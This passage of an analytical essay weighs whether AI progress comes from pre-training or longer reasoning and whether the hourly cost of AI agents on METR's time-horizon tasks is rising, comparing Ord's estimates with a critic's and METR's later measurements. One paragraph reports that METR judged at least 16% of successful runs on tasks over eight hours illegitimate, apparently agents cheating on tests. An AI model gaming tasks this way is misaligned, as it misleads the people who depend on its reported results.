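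According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A later model at 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large changes at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

The record supports the premise for the period Ord was writing about. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from RL, other training after the base model, and longer reasoning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o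 and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The premise failed as a forecast within months. OpenAI's base models began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. The line that Cotra and Denain fitted to these figures falls by about 0.12 between its bend in February 2026 and mid-November, compared with 0.08 for the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which is better still.

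The pseudonymous author gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this is mostly OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then did a few larger training runs in quick succession. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know it is true. If it is right, the line may not stay this steep.

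The record also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute, the subject of Ord's argument. Better training methods would lower the loss without extra chips. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Until OpenAI publishes one, its 2026 gains are evidence against a general stall in pre-training, but not clearly against a stall in the returns to compute.

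Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so without a correction the change could hide real progress in the flat stretch. The test text is also a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate the recent fall.

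Ivanov tested the worry about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measuring their base models' perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The choice of text hardly changed the main result, that models with equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight ones. Something other than better pre-training must account for that half, but the result does not show how much came from RL and how much from longer reasoning.

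The division matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, if the open-weight trend carries over to closed models. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, notes that such a cap would push developers to get more out of RL. If Ord is right about where the benefit of RL comes from, much of the gain would show up as longer and more expensive answers.

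## The cost of agent work per hour of human work, and what it does to forecasts

If the gains from RL training come mostly from longer reasoning, the best agents may become more expensive to run each year. Many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon to predict when AI will do a day's or a week's work. If part of the rise in that measure came from developers spending more on each task, AI could be capable of the work well before anyone could afford to use it.

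### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it takes the average of their successful times as the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

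chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s)

where t is the length of the task, s sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, the length at which the chance is 50%. The hours are human hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. A 50% chance also doesn't mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

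Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the best public models of early 2026 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. These horizons imply that s is about 0.67, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon should still succeed on 39% of 24-hour tasks. The horizon therefore depends partly on successes at much longer tasks.

Forecasts from this trend have tended to be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models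 such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off and doesn't try to keep the bill down. The chart therefore leaves open what happens to

hourly cost = cost of a task at the horizon / length of the horizon

If the horizon and the cost of a task both grow eightfold in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost of a task grows 16-fold while the horizon still grows eightfold, the hourly cost doubles every year, and an agent that starts at $10 an hour costs more than a $120-an-hour engineer after about three and a half years.

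### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025, Ord tried to estimate these hourly costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that plots the horizon each model reaches under different spending limits. Each limit is the same number of dollars for every task, and a run that hasn't finished when it reaches the limit counts as a failure. Ord didn't use METR's total spending because METR often lets agents run far beyond the point where they stop improving.

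Ord divided each limit by the horizon it produced to get an hourly cost. On logarithmic axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line of slope 1, and a model is cheapest per hour where its curve just touches such a line. Ord calls this point the sweet spot. Doubling the limit more than doubles the horizon below the sweet spot and less than doubles it above.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
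|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Software engineer | Any length | $120 |

These rates imply that GPT-5 needed a spending limit of about $10 per task to reach a 45-minute horizon and about $240 to reach a two-hour one, which is 25 times the money for a horizon 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon, o3 needed a limit of $525 for a 50% chance of success.

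Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and near their plateaus. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects growth in inference compute that can't continue, and practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind it.

Ord suspected that the true costs of OpenAI's models were several times lower than METR's estimates, which were based on the cost of o1, an older and expensive model. A later METR chart measured in tokens instead of dollars supports this suspicion, because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. Some agents also don't submit their answer until the last moment, so their curves look flat and then jump. Ord also compared cost with horizon, not with release date, for a small set of models, which is weak evidence of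 a trend over time even if the prices are correct.

### What successful runs cost

A critic reached the opposite conclusion in a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, using METR's public data on individual runs. For each model, the critic took successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its horizon and compared the cost of each run with the cost of a person doing the same task. At the current frontier, a successful run typically cost about 3% as much as a person, or $3.60 per hour of human work at Ord's $120 rate. That share had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

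The critic then asked how much progress slows if a company refuses to spend more than a fixed share of the human cost on any task. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a successful run stays under the cap ≥ 50%

The length of task that AI agents can complete has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether agent cost was capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost or not capped. If human work costs $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 of agent spending per hour of human work. Some models were excluded under the tighter caps because they cost too much.

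### Why the two methods disagree

GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. But under Ord's method, its horizon reaches that range only with a spending limit of more than $10 per task.

The extra money pays for longer tasks. In the critic's data, GPT-5's horizon grew from about 30 seconds to 3.5 hours as the spending limit rose. Most of the growth came from tasks under 16 minutes when the limit was below $1, and from tasks of 4 to 16 hours when it was above $10. With a lower limit, runs on those long tasks stop early and count as failures, which lowers the fitted curve and moves its 50% point to shorter tasks. Ord's method then divides the price of a long task by the length of a much shorter one.

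If every run costs $1 per hour of human work, and an agent's two-hour horizon depends on some successes at eight-hour tasks, the spending limit has to be $8. Ord's method divides that limit by the two-hour horizon and gives $4 an hour, four times the true cost. When the critic applied a version of the method to METR's data, it gave $5 to $59 an hour, between 9 and 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon. Because the error varies so much between models, a rise in Ord's figures could easily come from a rise in the error.

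The main disagreement is about the budget. Ord sets the same limit for a five-minute task and an eight-hour one, while the critic's cap grows with the size of the task. In a July review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) similarly distinguishes a fixed budget for every task from an average budget that depends on a task's difficulty. Ord's version suits a buyer who can't tell large tasks from small ones in advance and has to set one limit for all. But even that buyer pays only for the tokens each run uses, and most runs on short tasks end far below the limit, so the critic's figures are closer to an actual bill.

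### How well the reply holds up

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, but a customer also pays for failed ones. Near the horizon about half the runs fail, so the customer pays for about one failure per success. If a failed GPT-5 run cost five times as much as a successful one, each success on a 90-minute task would cost $7.74 in tokens, about 4% of the $180 an engineer would charge. When the critic included failures, the shares rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

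Checking could cost much more than the tokens. If an engineer needs 15 minutes, or $30, to judge each attempt, the formula (C + V) / R gives about $68 per success in the same example. That is well below $180 but nearly nine times the token bill. The 3% figure therefore fits tasks with an automatic test better than tasks a person has to review.

Metavert reports that METR, in a May 2026 risk report, judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Cheating probably costs less than doing the work, so these runs would make the longest tasks look cheaper than they are.

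The test with spending caps is the stronger part of the reply because it doesn't depend on what failed runs would have cost. A run that succeeded for $3 would also have succeeded under a $4 cap. The test does assume that a company can estimate how long a person would take on each task, since the cap depends on that estimate.

The critic's cost estimates are rough because METR's data give only a total token count for most runs. The critic multiplied that count by the average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 that average would be $6 per million tokens, while rereading cached text costs $0.10. Most of an agent's tokens are reread history, so this method could greatly overstate the cost. The critic checked a few estimates against exact costs from METR and found the estimates reasonable, perhaps because METR's totals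 leave out some of the reread text. OpenRouter also charges twice Anthropic's own price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes an early model look more expensive than it was and could hide a small rise in cost since then.

METR also ran its models in different scaffolds. Liu and Han found that changing the scaffold altered one model's cost by at most a factor of 3.2, which could hide a modest trend but not a steep one.

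Both sides depend on METR's estimates of human time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those estimates included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and change hourly costs too. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The estimated trend in cost is therefore more reliable than the estimated level, unless METR happened to use more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

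### Larger tasks or more compute for the same work

An agent can cost more to run because its task is larger, in which case a person would also charge more, or because it uses more compute for the same amount of work. Ryan Greenblatt draws this distinction in Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. Suppose one model does one-hour tasks for $3 and its successor does ten-hour tasks for $30. The successor's bill is ten times higher, but both models cost 2.5% of what an engineer would, and developers could make the same kind of gain again. If the successor needs $600 for a ten-hour task, it already costs half as much as the engineer, and if that share doubled, it would no longer be cheaper.

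Greenblatt expects a model's horizon to rise roughly in proportion to spending at first and then level off. A better model extends the range over which the rise is proportional. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, though some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on much more compute relative to human cost. The essay's charts use invented data, so evidence for this view has to come from measurements like the critic's.

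Ord pointed out in response that, in METR's data, the horizon at first grows more than proportionally with spending, for some models as the fifth power or faster. Fithian (2026) suggests a possible reason in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. After refitting the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small increase in spending could therefore extend an agent's horizon across most of that range, sharply lowering the hourly cost without any improvement in the agent. From 30 minutes upward, difficulty rises steadily with length, so hourly costs are easier to compare.

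Greenblatt also pointed out that METR's curves come from cutting off long runs early. An agent told it had only $5 might submit something sooner, so the curves probably understate what a small budget can buy. Ord accepted this. The sweet spots and the minimum cost of a task are therefore not known very well.

### What METR has measured since

In July 2026 METR directly compared spending on agents and people, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would make as much progress as the agent for the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR used interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record to conclude that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or about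 $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then had six models try to improve a recent record, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. After METR retested the results, Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. A 1.5% gain is worth about 24 hours of human work, so a $10,000 run that achieved it would cost around $420 per hour of work replaced.

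That is far above the critic's $3.60, mainly because the critic counted only tokens. Experiments on rented chips made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold used them inefficiently. The contest problem is also open-ended, and skilled people had already worked on it for two years. Some of the gap may come from an error in the human estimate, which leaves out the cost of the contributors' own chips. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

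Spending more may greatly extend the horizon on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that models available on March 1, 2026 have a 50% horizon of between a month and several years of human work on such software tasks, if the agents may spend as much as a person would cost. METR's estimate for the best public model at the time was about 12 hours. The two figures cover different tasks, and better scaffolds account for some of the difference, but a company could clearly have good reason to spend more than 3% of human cost.

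### The falling price of a fixed capability

The dispute so far concerns what agents cost when they are new. Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available at its release, so the analysis can't show how quickly the same work gets cheaper. If an agent costs r times as much as a person, and the price of its capability falls by a factor of f each year, the two cost the same after

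wait in years = log(r) / log(f)

For o3 at its full horizon, the highest figure in Ord's analysis, r is $350 / $120, or 2.9. The wait then depends on f, and estimates of f differ enormously:

| Estimate | What it measures | Price falls each year by | Wait for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence* | List price per token across all models, adjusted for quality | 1.7× | 25 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Better hardware and algorithms only | about 4× | 9 months |
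| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability | 5–10× | 6–8 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | Cost of running a whole benchmark index | 73× | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier | Price per token of a model that reaches a given score | 9–900× | 2–6 months |

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the price per token at a given level of quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This rate covers all models on sale, many of which are poor value. The other estimates of total price track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which falls much faster because one good new model is enough to lower it.

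Ruiloba Portilla multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model needed to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of many benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 per year. The weighted average was about 32,000, because at one score level the trend line starts from o1, which was expensive and used many tokens. Without that level, the weighted average is 27. Such estimates depend heavily on the price of the first model to reach a score.

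Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on a set of graduate-level science questions. That analysis ignored the number of tokens used, which reasoning models have greatly increased. Epoch AI now considers it poor evidence on this question, partly because developers may have trained later models on the benchmarks. Its newer figure of 5-fold to 10-fold a year is a rough judgement. In one example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

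*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the decline into hardware, at about 1.3 times a year, and algorithms, at about 3.2 times a year on GPQA Diamond for open-weight models. Together they give about 4 times a year. Other savings, such as training a small model on a larger one's outputs, add to that.

For agents on long tasks, the lower half of the table is probably too optimistic. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in practice, and that below some size a model may not be able to work as a general agent. Buyers also have to change models to get the saving, because developers seldom cut the price of an existing one. In the data behind *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the posted price of a closed-weight model changed in only 4.8% of months.

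Prices could also stop falling for a time. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that AI companies are keeping prices low to attract customers and will raise them as they prepare to go public.

### What each view implies for forecasts

If the critic is right, a forecaster can use METR's trend directly to predict when agents will do work affordably, at least for tasks that are cheap to check. Higher spending would only bring the dates forward. Raising spending from 3% of human cost to the full cost allows 33 times as much compute per task. Greenblatt gives an illustrative rate of eight times more compute per doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the extra spending adds about 1.7 doublings, or six months of progress at the current pace.

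If Ord is right, forecasters need to add a wait, and the wait grows. Suppose the best agents already cost more than people and their hourly cost rises by a factor of g each year. The horizon that a buyer can afford then takes

1 + log(g) / log(f)

times as long to double as METR's horizon does. With hourly costs tripling every year and the price of a fixed capability falling sevenfold, the doubling time goes from 3.6 months to 5.6. With prices falling only 1.7-fold a year, it goes to about 11 months. Even then the affordable horizon would roughly double each year, so Ord's concern would delay the forecasts without reversing them.

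The run data support the critic's view for models with horizons of minutes to hours. It is less certain that the 3% holds for a working week, where it would put a successful 40-hour task at about $144 in tokens. METR's speedrun shows that experiments can add a lot to the bill for research. A company that plans to replace a researcher should therefore budget for chips as well as tokens. It should probably also budget for a person to decide which results to keep, since the speedrun's maintainer judged only about 60% of the gain from Claude Opus 4.8 worth merging.
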